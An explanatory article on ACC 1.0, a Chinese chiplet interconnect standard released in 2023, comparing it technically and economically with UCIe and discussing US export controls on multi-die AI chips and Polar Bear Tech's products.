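# ACC 1.0, a Chinese chiplet interconnect standard, and UCIe

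## Chiplets and the groups writing standards for them, 2020 to 2022

ACC 1.0, the Advanced Cost-driven Chiplet Interface, is a Chinese specification for links that carry data between separate pieces of silicon inside one chip package. It came out in February 2023, about a year after Intel and nine other companies founded a group to promote an international specification for such links, Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe). ACC was designed for packaging that Chinese suppliers could already make at low cost, which matters to an industry with limited access to the best foreign factories.

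### Why designers split a chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Traditionally, a chip was a single die in a protective package. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies in the same package. The circuits and rules that two dies use to exchange data are called a die-to-die interface.

Designers usually split a chip into chiplets because of manufacturing defects. Defects fall on the wafer more or less at random, and a single one can ruin a die, so a larger die is more likely to fail. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of dies that work) equals exp(−area × defect density). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical factory with 0.2 defects per square centimetre.

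| Illustration, not factory data | One 800 mm² die | Four 200 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects per die | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Yield | about 20% | about 67% |
| Silicon needed for 800 mm² of working dies | about 4,000 mm² | about 1,200 mm² |

The gain comes entirely from testing the small dies before assembly. If the manufacturer assembled four untested small dies, the chance that all four worked would be 0.67 to the fourth power, which is again 20%. Testing lets it discard only the bad small dies, whereas a single flaw in the large die would waste all 800 mm².

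*Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) estimates how much of this saving remains in a real product. Its yield formula is (1 + area × defect density / c)^(−c), where c reflects how defects cluster. This predicts slightly higher yields than the exponential above and approaches it for large c. The paper also includes costs that the yield argument leaves out. The die-to-die interface takes up area on every chiplet, 10% in the paper's examples, and each chiplet design needs its own set of masks, the stencils for printing it. Assembly can also fail. If each of n dies bonds correctly with probability y, all of them do so with probability y^n, and a failure wastes good dies along with the package.

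Whether splitting a chip saves money depends heavily on the manufacturing process. At 5 nm, defects account for more than half the cost of making an 800 mm² die, and splitting it clearly saves money. At 14 nm, an older process, better yield still saves up to 35%, but interface and packaging add overheads of more than 25% on an ordinary substrate and more than 50% with a silicon interposer. Feng and Ma concluded that expensive packaging is worth the money only for dies from an advanced process. According to *China's Fully Independent and Controllable Chiplet High-Speed Serial Port Standard*, the fullest account of ACC's release, Chinese factories struggled to mass-produce at 14 nm and below and got low yields on large dies. China's low yields therefore strengthen the case for splitting dies, but its reliance on older processes makes expensive packaging harder to justify.

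Production volume also matters, because with design costs included, splitting the 800 mm² system at 5 nm saved money only at around two million units. Reusing one 7 nm chiplet in three products, which contained one, two and four copies of it, cut the chip design cost of the largest product by nearly three quarters.

Combining four 14 nm dies fits more transistors into a package, but the transistors are no smaller or more efficient than those on a single 14 nm die, and sending data between dies takes extra energy. These limits qualify a hope that was common when ACC appeared. In Tom's Hardware's *China Develops Domestic Chiplet Interface*, Anton Shilov argued that customers of Chinese factories could not compete with leading-edge products using single dies but had much better chances with several.

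### Packages, links and private standards

A standard package (2D) holds its dies side by side on an ordinary organic substrate, a small, inexpensive laminated board with coarse wiring. An advanced package (2.5D) connects them through a silicon interposer (a slab of silicon underneath the dies) or a smaller silicon bridge. *Interface technology and standardization in context of chiplet* (Wang, Sha and Wang, 2022) reports that the wires on such silicon are roughly one micrometre wide and one micrometre apart, tens of times finer than on a printed circuit board.

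The wiring largely determines the kind of link. Where hundreds of fine wires fit between two dies, designers can use a parallel link, with many slower lanes (data paths) and fairly simple circuits. A coarse substrate has room for fewer wires, which favours a serial link, with a few very fast lanes. Fast signals weaken and blur as they travel, so circuits at both ends have to restore them. Wang and colleagues noted that the serial circuits in ordinary connections between chips can tolerate a loss of 36 decibels, at which about one four-thousandth of the signal's power arrives, but that this takes extra area and energy. Dies in the same package are so close together that a much lighter design is enough.

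The three engineers recommended short serial links at 32 to 112 Gb/s per lane for AI chips and graphics processors. For processors whose many cores must keep their copies of data consistent, they preferred parallel links because they have a shorter delay. ACC is a serial standard, and UCIe is a parallel one.

Other die-to-die links existed before ACC 1.0 and UCIe. AMD had Infinity Fabric and Nvidia had NVLink, and since each company controlled all the dies in its packages, it didn't need to agree on an interface with other companies. Intel developed a parallel link, the Advanced Interface Bus (AIB), out of a project with the US defence research agency DARPA. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, published another, Bunch of Wires. If a company wants to combine a processor die from one supplier with an accelerator from another, both suppliers have to follow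 the same interface. Private links therefore keep the savings from reusing chiplets within a single firm.

Wang and colleagues did not expect one interface to win quickly. They pointed to HDMI and DisplayPort, two video connections backed by different companies that have coexisted for years, and argued that market position and politics usually matter more than engineering in such contests. They also wanted China to set up its own standards organisation, partly because Chinese firms could not be sure they would be able to buy foreign chiplets. Wang Hongpeng, the lead author, had a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a chip company that works on high-speed interfaces.

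### UCIe and its first Chinese members

Intel wrote the original UCIe specification, building on AIB, and then gave it away. Its March 2022 announcement, *Industry Leaders Foster Open Ecosystem for Chiplet-Based Design*, named nine partners: the chip designers AMD, Arm and Qualcomm, the manufacturers Samsung and TSMC, the packaging company ASE, and the data-centre operators Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft. The group incorporated that June, according to *SoC Construction Using UCIe* (2023) by Debendra Das Sharma, the Intel engineer who chairs the group.

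Chinese companies joined UCIe almost immediately. VeriSilicon, which licenses ready-made circuit designs (known as IP) to chip makers, joined in April 2022 and was among the first members from mainland China, according to eeNews Europe. The company planned to use the specification in designs for tablets, self-driving cars and data centres, and to help write the next version. In August, Nvidia and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba joined the board. The member list in *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2024) also includes the phone-chip designer Unisoc, the server maker xFusion, the design-software firm Xpeedic, the Xi'an memory company UniIC, and Tongfu, one of China's large chip-packaging companies.

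This is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's 2023 claim that adopting UCIe made little sense for Chinese companies because Washington might restrict exports of advanced chiplets. That concern is reasonable for a firm that hopes to buy chiplets abroad, but it applies much less to the specification itself, which a Chinese designer can build into dies for a Chinese package. Membership is still weak evidence that a company plans to make UCIe products, since it may join a standards group mainly to see what its competitors are planning.

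### The China Chiplet League and the Xi'an institute

The China Chiplet League, also translated as the China Chiplet Industry Alliance, launched in September 2020 at the Xi'an Hard Technology Conference, eighteen months before UCIe. DigiTimes noted that the United States imposed export restrictions on SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, at the same time. The league's founders set out to write common interconnect standards and build an open platform for chiplet technology. They wanted companies to lead the work within national industrial policy.

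By June 2022, Wang and colleagues had described a draft standard with the same English name that ACC has today. They said the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Core Technology in Xi'an was leading the drafting. The work therefore began no later than three months after UCIe's launch, but it is unclear whether it began before the launch.

In February 2023 Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a Tsinghua University computer scientist, presented the finished ACC 1.0 at an AI research conference in Xi'an on behalf of the China Chiplet League, which issued it. The Xi'an institute had led the drafting. At that point ACC 1.0 was the league's own document, with applications pending to register it as a group standard (the Chinese category for standards from associations) and as an industry standard.

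The press coverage is weaker evidence for this attribution than its volume suggests, because Tom's Hardware relied on DigiTimes, which relied on the Chinese outlet Cailianshe and a statement from the institute. The journal paper by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence because it came out eight months before the release. It also shows that the institute was in charge of the draft, and that the league was already more than two years old when Shilov, in the Tom's Hardware article, called it newly formed and found the institute's role unclear.

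The league's member companies are much harder to identify. Wang and colleagues listed only the types of organisation that drafted the standard: IP suppliers from China and abroad, leading Chinese packaging firms, and Chinese makers of systems and applications. A March 2023 report carried by Design & Reuse gave similar categories, all of them domestic. Neither of these sources names a company, and the release account doesn't either. Chinese standards usually list their drafting organisations in a foreword, so the text of the standard may name them. jia.je's *Chiplet 接口*, a set of technical notes, links to a draft of an automotive version, ACC_RV 1.0.

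The people behind the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Core Technology in Xi'an have ties to the similarly named Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which is part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, founded the Beijing institute. Kaisheng Ma, an assistant professor there, runs a research group on chip architecture and is the Ma of the cost model above.

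Ma also founded Polar Bear Tech, the one company that clearly connects these groups. According to *Polar Bear Tech*, a profile by the semiconductor conference organiser ISES, the firm grew out of the Beijing institute, was incubated at the Xi'an institute and registered on 9 July 2021, with Ma as chief scientist. It wants to sell general-purpose chiplets that other companies can combine with their own, which would spare them much of the time and one-off cost of designing a large chip. Gabriella reported in *Polar Bear Tech secures new funding* that the firm has licensed its die-to-die interface, PB Link, to others. Laoyaoba, a Chinese semiconductor news site, describes PB Link as based on a domestic "high-speed chiplet interconnect standard". That wording fits ACC, though it is not ACC's formal title.

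The institute that led the drafting of ACC had also incubated a company with products to sell in the same field. This is not unusual, since Intel wrote UCIe and makes chips that use such links. But Intel's nine partners publicly endorsed the specification on the first day, and several of them compete with Intel. Nobody can check whether the company's competitors also backed ACC without knowing who the league's members are.

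### CCITA and a different standard

The evidence suggests that ACC did not come from the China Computer Interconnect Technology Alliance (CCITA), another body that some accounts credit with the standard. Neither the release account nor the 2022 journal paper mentions CCITA, and CCITA has different leaders. Its secretary-general is Hao Qinfen, a professor at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also directs an institute for chip interconnects in Wuxi. ISES's *Focusing on the Collaboration and Leverage between UCIe and China Chiplet Standards* (2025), the programme of a panel discussion, lists Hao as moderator and Ma as a panelist for Polar Bear Tech. Ma's biography there lists no post at CCITA.

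The confusion probably arises because China was preparing more than one chiplet standard. People tend to associate CCITA with "Technical requirements for chiplet interface bus" (T/CESA 1248). The prefix marks it as a group standard of the China Electronics Standardization Association, so it is a separate document from ACC. CCITA's involvement in it is plausible but unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed who led the drafting and whether the standard borrows technically from UCIe. Hao's biography in the panel programme does not mention the standard.

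Hao's later work gives a better idea of how this second group sees UCIe. In March 2024 the IEEE, an engineering association, approved a project to define a data bus for chiplets, with Hao as chair of the working group. The plan includes an adapter layer to bridge the differences between the physical layers of existing standards, which turn bits into electrical signals and back. This design would let chiplets with different links work together while leaving the existing standards in place.

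## What ACC 1.0 specified in 2023 and how it differed from UCIe

### What the release made public

The China Chiplet League presented ACC 1.0 in February 2023. The English-language press first covered it in March, with almost no engineering detail. Design & Reuse's *China forms its own chiplet standard amid isolation* (2023) noted that the Chinese report behind the story gave no details of the standard. The Cailianshe report and the Xi'an institute's statement are not readily available in the original, so the main source remains *China's Fully Independent and Controllable Chiplet High-Speed Serial Port Standard*, an English translation on a component distributor's website. Because the text is promotional, it is good evidence of what ACC's sponsors claimed but does little to show that the claims were true.

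The account gives one technical figure for ACC, a speed of "32G or more", which the translation calls a bandwidth in one place and a frequency in another. Since the account compares this figure with UCIe's top lane speed, the unit is almost certainly Gb/s per lane. The public descriptions of ACC 1.0 do not give its reach (how far apart the dies can be), error rate, latency (the delay across the link) or energy per bit. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot check whether ACC performs better or worse than UCIe on a given package.

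The sponsors also promised "attractive licensing prices", which suggests that they meant to charge for the standard. Anyone can request the UCIe specification from the consortium's website and receive it within a few days, according to jia.je. Companies that join the consortium get some intellectual property protection when they build products.

### The layers of the automotive draft

More is known about the structure of ACC_RV 1.0, a related draft standard for road vehicles. It may differ from the general standard, so it is only a guide to how ACC 1.0 works. jia.je lists four layers, and data leaving a die passes through them in order.

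The protocol layer determines what the data means, for example whether a message is a request to read memory or the reply. The draft supports three options:

- CXL 3.0, in its standard format with 256-byte flits (fixed-size blocks). Compute Express Link (CXL) lets processors and accelerators share memory and keep copies of each other's data.
- AXI 4.0, a protocol from Arm that many designers already use to connect the parts of a single chip.
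- A custom stream, for companies with their own format.

The link layer makes delivery reliable and adapts the chosen protocol to the link. A digital physical layer and an electrical physical layer sit below it, but jia.je gives only their names. In comparable interfaces, the digital part spreads data over the lanes and runs calibration at start-up, while the electrical part drives voltages onto the wires and reads them at the other end.

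UCIe divides the work in much the same way, except that it treats the physical layer as one.

| Task | ACC_RV 1.0 draft, from jia.je's summary | UCIe 1.0 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | CXL 3.0, AXI 4.0, custom stream | PCIe, CXL, streaming (AXI and others) |
| Reliable delivery | Link layer, method not described | Die-to-die adapter, with checksums and resending |
| Signalling | Digital and electrical layers, no figures | One physical layer, 4 to 32 GT/s per lane |
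| Position of contacts on the die | Not described | Fixed layouts |

The two standards overlap most in the protocol layer, the top layer of each. Both can carry CXL's 256-byte flits, and the only major protocol that UCIe lists and the ACC draft doesn't is PCI Express (PCIe), the usual connection for expansion cards in a computer. A designer could therefore keep much of a chip's internal logic when moving from one interface to the other, but would still have to replace the circuits that connect to the wires.

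### How UCIe 1.0 and 1.1 work

UCIe's adapter protects data with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. In the simplest format, it takes 64 bytes from the protocol layer and adds a two-byte header and a two-byte checksum, which makes a 68-byte flit. The receiving die repeats the calculation and signals the sender to resend the flit if the results differ. According to Das Sharma, the checksum always catches any three flipped bits in the 128 bytes it covers. One version of the 256-byte flit has a checksum for each half, which shortens the delay.

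In UCIe 1.0, streaming protocols such as AXI had to bypass the adapter, so companies using them had to build their own error checking. UCIe 1.1, released in August 2023, let these protocols use the adapter and share a link with PCIe or CXL. It also added features for cars, including an error counter on each lane that lets software detect a deteriorating connection before it fails.

The physical layer consists of modules, each with 16 data lanes in each direction in a standard package and 64 in an advanced one. A link uses one, two or four modules. The sending die transmits a clock signal alongside the data, so the receiver does not have to work out the timing from the data itself. A separate slow connection, the sideband, is always on and handles start-up and debugging. Advanced packages have spare lanes to replace faulty ones. *Chiplets on Wheels* (Narashiman, Venkat and colleagues, 2024)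 explains that a module with a fault in a standard package falls back to half its width.

UCIe also fixes the layout of the bumps, the tiny solder contacts under a die. This helps address a concern raised by Tom's Hardware that a 5 nm chiplet might be physically and electrically incompatible with a 28 nm one. UCIe's designers wanted dies from different factories and processes to work together, and allowed for different bump spacings within each type of package.

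Das Sharma presented the main figures in *High-Bandwidth and Low-Latency Standardized Interconnect for an Open Chiplet Ecosystem* (2023), in the same month that the league released ACC.

| UCIe 1.0 | Standard package | Advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Lane speed | 4 to 32 GT/s | 4 to 32 GT/s |
| Distance between bumps | 100 to 130 µm | 25 to 55 µm |
| Reach | up to 25 mm | up to 2 mm |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge | 28 to 224 GB/s | 165 to 1,317 GB/s |
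| Energy per bit (target) | 0.5 pJ | 0.25 pJ |
| Latency, sender plus receiver (target) | under 2 ns | under 2 ns |

UCIe sends one bit per transfer, so 32 GT/s equals 32 Gb/s. The energy and latency figures are design targets that a real product may miss. UCIe 1.1 kept all these figures.

### Lanes, die edge and power for 1 TB/s

Suppose one large AI die has to send 1 TB/s to another, which is a plausible rate. That is 8,000 Gb/s, which takes 250 lanes at 32 Gb/s or 125 at 64 Gb/s. The main attraction of a fast serial link on a coarse substrate is that it needs fewer lanes, half as many in this case.

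The saving in wires may be smaller than the saving in lanes. UCIe uses one wire per data lane, whereas fast serial links usually send each signal over a pair of wires to cancel noise. If ACC does this, 125 lanes at 64 Gb/s need 250 wires, as many as UCIe needs to carry the same amount of data at 32 Gb/s. The public accounts don't mention whether ACC uses pairs, or whether it defines a 64 Gb/s rate at all.

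Power is the number of bits per second times the energy per bit. At UCIe's target of 0.5 pJ/bit for a standard package, 8 trillion bits per second draw 4 watts. At the target for an advanced package, they draw 2 watts. Lane speed affects power only through the energy per bit, which is often higher for faster lanes because they need more elaborate circuits. The missing energy figure for ACC matters because every extra 0.5 pJ/bit would add 4 watts.

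Packaging affects the space a UCIe link occupies much more. The bandwidth figures per millimetre count traffic in both directions, so 1 TB/s each way needs about 9 mm of die edge in a standard package and 1.5 mm in an advanced one. On a square 200 mm² die, which is about 14 mm on each side, the standard-package link would take up most of one side and leave less room for memory and other connections.

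### The sponsors' cost argument

According to the release account, Chinese companies had mastered traditional packaging and made some progress in 2.5D packaging, but were far behind the international leaders in wiring density. The sponsors therefore wanted an interface with lower packaging requirements. They described UCIe as a low-speed, low-latency interface that needed advanced packaging, and estimated that this packaging could make up 60% to 70% or more of a chip's total cost.

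ACC's proponents accepted that UCIe could be worth the money for very high-performance chips made in large volumes. ACC was for products with tighter budgets, smaller volumes and less secure supply chains. They also pointed out that foreign IP suppliers controlled the core technology of high-speed serial links, so Chinese companies had few domestic options for them.

The cost comparison has a serious gap because it leaves out UCIe's standard-package version, which needs no interposer or silicon bridge and still runs at up to 32 GT/s per lane. Chinese designers could therefore use UCIe without an interposer. Das Sharma later told DigiTimes that carmakers could choose 2D packaging for budget-conscious applications and reserve 2.5D or 3D for chips that needed more bandwidth.

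A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Chinese substrates might be too coarse or too inconsistent for UCIe to run at full speed over 25 mm, and a serial interface with stronger signal-recovery circuits might cope better. Narashiman and colleagues describe a commercial serial link from the American company Synopsys that runs at up to 112 Gb/s per lane and reaches 50 mm over an organic substrate, twice UCIe's limit. If ACC has a similar reach, it has an advantage in large packages, where some dies are far apart, but its sponsors published no measurements on a Chinese substrate.

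Parallel links can also cover such distances on cheap substrates. The 2023 survey *Wafer-scale Computing* describes a version of the open Bunch of Wires interface for organic substrates that reaches up to 50 mm. A designer using UCIe can also slow the lanes when the wiring is poor, though halving the speed doubles the die edge needed for the same bandwidth.

ACC would not have ended Chinese companies' reliance on foreign packaging supplies either. The sponsors acknowledged that China still depended on overseas suppliers for ABF substrates, the dense organic boards used under large processors. An interface that avoids silicon interposers still needs a substrate, and a chip with many fast lanes may need a high-quality one.

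### What packaging adds to the cost

The release account gives no source for its figure of 60% to 70%. The cost model by Feng and Ma offers a rough check. It adds up the price of the package and the value of everything that assembly failures waste:

packaging cost = raw package + interposer × (1/(y₁ × y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1) + substrate × (1/y₃ − 1) + good dies × (1/(y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1)

Here y₁ is the yield of the interposer, y₂ is the chance that one die bonds correctly, n is the number of dies, and y₃ is the chance that the interposer bonds correctly to the substrate. In an illustrative case with four dies, y₂ at 99% and y₃ at 98%, all the bonds succeed about 94% of the time, so the manufacturer loses good dies worth about 6% of the value of those it ships. Without an interposer, the loss is about 4%. An interposer therefore increases the loss of good dies, in addition to the cost of making it.

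Feng and Ma estimated that packaging made up about 50% of the manufacturing cost of a 7 nm system with 900 mm² of silicon and 2.5D packaging. In their model of AMD's 16-core processor, which combines 7 nm and 12 nm dies on an organic substrate, packaging made up 30%. The two systems also differ in size and design, so the difference between these percentages doesn't isolate the cost of an interposer.

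The sponsors' figure is higher than either estimate, but it is not absurd. If packaging costs as much as the dies, halving the cost of the dies raises packaging from 50% to 67% of the total. Dies from older processes are cheaper, so packaging could plausibly reach 60% to 70% of the cost of a Chinese chip with a large interposer. That cost comes from the interposer, and UCIe on a standard package doesn't need one. Some advanced packages also avoid a full interposer. *CATCH* (2025), a more recent cost model, describes small embedded silicon bridges as a way to get dense wiring while reducing cost and improving yield.

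Feng and Ma's model leaves out performance and power, and it assumes that all chiplets made with the same process use the same interface, with only the number of channels varying. It therefore cannot show whether ACC or UCIe is cheaper for a given bandwidth. Some of its data is private, and Feng and Ma thank "Polar Tech Inc." for in-house figures. The name resembles that of Polar Bear Tech, Ma's company, but the paper does not identify the firm further.

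ACC's sponsors recommended it for products with limited shipments, but such products may never reach the break-even point in Feng and Ma's model, which is about two million units for a large 5 nm system. That point is higher for smaller systems. A cheaper package lowers the cost of each unit but does little to reduce the cost of designing several chiplets. Low-volume products can avoid that design cost only by reusing existing chiplets. The sponsors called for a shared library of chiplets but admitted that China did not yet have a commercially viable chiplet product.

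### Why latency matters less for AI chips

ACC's sponsors acknowledged that its main technical weakness is latency. They recommended it for chips whose data moves in a fixed, predictable pattern. The order of a neural network's calculations is known in advance, so a compiler can schedule the next block of data to cross the link while the chip works on the current one. If that work takes 10 microseconds, an extra 20 nanoseconds of latency makes almost no difference, as long as the link has enough bandwidth.

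Some processor cores have to keep their copies of data consistent, a requirement known as cache coherence. Such a core often cannot predict when it will need a value that another core has just changed, so it has to send a request and wait. The request and the reply each have to cross between chiplets, and UCIe allows 2 ns per crossing, which is six clock cycles for a processor running at 3 GHz.

The equivalent number for ACC is not public. Das Sharma puts the latency of serial links in data-centre networks at more than 20 ns, or 60 cycles, plus over 100 ns for error correction. Those links send signals through cables and circuit boards, so their latency is a poor estimate for a link inside a package. But it shows how much delay a serial design can add when it has to recover badly weakened signals.

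ACC's sponsors warned that this delay would greatly reduce performance if each die held a single processor core. They saw less of a problem with a die whose cores were already connected to one another and only had to exchange data with an accelerator. The automotive draft's support for CXL does not solve the problem, because the messages CXL uses to keep copies of data consistent still have to cross the link.

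AI chips can tolerate ACC's latency because their data is predictable. UCIe can carry the same traffic with lower latency, so predictability is not a reason to prefer ACC. The choice between them still depends on cost, reach and supply.

### The claim of compatibility at 32G

The sponsors also argued that ACC and UCIe were compatible at 32 Gb/s per lane, which was then the highest speed UCIe defined and the lowest ACC defined.

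Two chiplets need much more than a shared lane speed to work together. Their bumps have to line up, and both dies must use the same voltages, clocking and start-up procedure. They must also format data and handle transmission errors in the same way. Das Sharma adds requirements beyond the link, such as power delivery, reset and security. To check all this, the UCIe consortium planned to test products against a "golden die", a reference chiplet mounted in the same package.

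UCIe's rules make the claim harder to defend. A UCIe die must support every defined speed up to its maximum, so a 32 GT/s part must also run at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 GT/s. An interface that implements only ACC's range cannot meet that requirement. A company could put both interfaces on one die, or place a converter between an ACC chiplet and a UCIe chiplet, but either would take up silicon and add cost. The claim makes more sense as a division of the market by speed, with UCIe below 32 Gb/s and ACC above it. UCIe 3.0 ended that division in August 2025 by adding 48 and 64 GT/s (Yang, 2025, *UCIe 3.0, the open chip interconnect standard, has been officially released*).

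## AI accelerators built from chiplets under export controls, 2023 to 2026

### Hopes and doubts in 2022 and 2023

ACC came out while Chinese engineers were arguing over whether chiplets could make up for the chipmaking tools China could not buy. Optimists wanted to combine several 14 nm dies, which Chinese factories could produce, with other chips to match a processor made at 7 nm or even 3 nm. The South China Morning Post covered the argument in 2022. In *Tech war*, Che quoted Wayne Dai, the head of VeriSilicon, who said chiplets would let China build up a "strategic stock" of advanced processors. Chinese companies could buy chiplets that US sanctions might later cover, store them, and package them when needed. An unnamed expert in the same article thought chiplets might improve the performance of Chinese-made chips but could not replace advanced chipmaking.

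Dai's proposal does little to answer that objection, because a stock of foreign chiplets eventually runs out. Dai also had a commercial interest in the technology, because VeriSilicon sells chip designs.

Chinese officials and investors backed the optimists. Reuters' 2023 analysis *Chip wars* found at least 20 policy documents that mentioned chiplets, as well as plans for new or larger factories worth over 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion). Public research funding was much smaller. A state fund planned to spend up to $6.5 million on academic chiplet projects over four years, according to Semafor's *China invests in 'Chiplet Valley' to bypass US sanctions* (2024). Yang Meng, the chairman of the Shenzhen chiplet company Chipuller, told Reuters that China and the United States were starting from the same point in chiplets, but warned that only a small part of China's large packaging industry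 was advanced.

The H100, an Nvidia AI chip that the United States had barred from export to China, has 80 billion transistors on a die of just over 800 mm², or about 100 million per mm². John Lorenz, an analyst at Yole Intelligence, gave the journalist Junko Yoshida a rough estimate that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would need around 3,000 mm² for the same number of transistors, a size he called "outrageous".

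This estimate implies about 27 million transistors per mm², which is typical of a 14 nm process. Standard lithography machines can print dies of up to about 860 mm², so SMIC would have to split the design into at least four dies. Chiplets would make such a processor possible, but it would need more than three times the silicon of an H100, and its transistors would be less efficient. The estimate overstates the silicon needed for Chinese chips made at 7 nm, where transistors are roughly three times as dense as at 14 nm.

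### How US rules count several dies in one package

An October 2022 export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to China, including chips that foreign factories make with US technology, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the rule also limited interconnect bandwidth, the speed of a chip's connections to other chips. A vendor could therefore comply by slowing a chip's connections while keeping its full computing power.

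In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the bandwidth limit with one on performance density. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area, in mm², of all its logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that factories generally use at 16 nm and below. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers the chip works on, added up over all its processing units. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

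The stricter of two tiers covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send lower-tier chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object. The table shows how the limits apply to a hypothetical data-centre die with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 500 mm².

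| Identical dies in the package | TPP | Logic area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 500 mm² | 3.0 | Below both tiers |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1,000 mm² | 3.0 | Lower tier |
| 4 | 6,000 | 2,000 mm² | 3.0 | Stricter tier |

Combining identical dies adds up their performance but leaves the density unchanged, so splitting a powerful processor into four dies does not avoid the limits. The density limit also applies to small chips in separate packages. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 250 mm² has a density of 6.4, which puts it in the stricter tier even though its TPP is a third of the 4,800 threshold. BIS wanted to stop buyers from acquiring many small chips that together equal a restricted one.

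A designer can reduce performance density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but only advanced silicon counts toward the area, so a 28 nm die with planar transistors adds nothing. The choice between ACC and UCIe affects neither measure.

In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply data much faster than ordinary memory. The limit is 2 GB/s per mm², according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, so a 100 mm² stack exceeds it above 200 GB/s. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the control can also apply to stacks made outside the United States, which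 matters because two of the main suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

The January 2025 rule for foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, explicitly covers multi-die packages. BIS worried that a customer could order dies that each looked harmless, then hire another company to package them into a restricted chip. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below belongs in the stricter tier. They can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list or meets certain conditions, but companies headquartered in China do not qualify. Otherwise, they can overcome it only if the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, this limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

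Thirty billion transistors take up 300 mm² at the H100's density, so four equal dies could be no larger than 75 mm² each. The same number of transistors would take up about 1,100 mm² at the density implied by Lorenz's estimate for SMIC.

The foundry rule also makes ACC less useful to a Chinese company that wants to order 7 nm dies abroad and have a Chinese supplier combine them on an inexpensive substrate. BIS's list of approved packaging companies includes none headquartered in China, so the foundry would need a licence to supply those dies, however small the finished chip. ACC is therefore most useful for dies made in Chinese factories or on older foreign processes.

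In 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on some finished chips while tightening the foundry rule. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. In April, BIS (2026) gave chip designers until the end of the year to apply for approved status under the foundry rule.

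Another rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule narrows the ways to overcome the foundry presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. BIS (2026) says the rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to import a finished American accelerator than to have a foreign foundry make its own design.

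### Polar Bear Tech's chips and PB Link

Polar Bear Tech, which the Xi'an institute incubated, has the clearest documented connection to ACC. It launched its Qiming 930 chip in February 2023, the same month the China Chiplet League presented the standard. *China's Polar Bear Tech secures significant funding for next-gen Chiplet development* (Gabriella, 2023) describes a central control die, with processor cores based on the open RISC-V instruction set, that connects to several functional chiplets through high-speed interfaces. The company suggested using the chip for AI inference, privacy computing and industrial applications.

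The design follows from the company's business plan. In *Chiplet Chip Company Polar Bear Tech Closes New Funding Round*, Zhang (2023) explains that customers waste much of a general-purpose AI chip's capacity, while a custom chip costs too much. Polar Bear Tech planned to sell a standard hub chiplet, specialised chiplets, and the interface between them. A customer could then change the specialised chiplets and keep the hub.

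Gabriella's report gives neither the process node of the Qiming 930 nor its speed. It says only that the company's AI processing unit averaged over 70% utilisation on mainstream AI models. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that a program uses, so 70% could mean 7 trillion operations per second on one chip and 70 trillion on another. The figure therefore cannot be used to compare the Qiming 930 with an Nvidia chip or with the US limits.

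The packaging trial is more relevant to ACC, which its sponsors designed for Chinese packaging suppliers. Polar Bear Tech said it had validated the Qiming 930's manufacturing process within the Chinese packaging supply chain, and that several AI companies were testing the chip. This is some evidence that Chinese suppliers could assemble a multi-die processor in early 2023. But the report omits the package type and yield, so it does not show whether they could do so cheaply in large numbers. It also omits the name of the interface between the dies.

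PB Link, the company's own die-to-die interface, came out in 2023 too. IC Online's *Arctic Core Secures Investment from Xi'an Caijin and WOG Optoelectronics*, which translates the company's name as Arctic Core, also describes PB Link as based on a Chinese standard, while Gabriella says the company developed it itself. The two descriptions are compatible if Polar Bear Tech designed its own version of a shared specification. Neither article mentions ACC by name or gives PB Link's lane speed, reach or energy per bit, so it is unclear whether PB Link meets ACC's minimum of 32 Gb/s per lane.

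The next products were the Qiming 935 hub chiplet and an AI chiplet called Big Bear Constellation. IC Online reports that both have taped out, meaning that the company has sent the finished designs to a factory. The company's newer Zeus AI module supports transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, and handles 4- to 16-bit numbers. Polar Bear Tech aims it at self-driving cars and robots. Gabriella had also reported plans to tape out a graphics chiplet in 2024 or later, but IC Online does not mention one.

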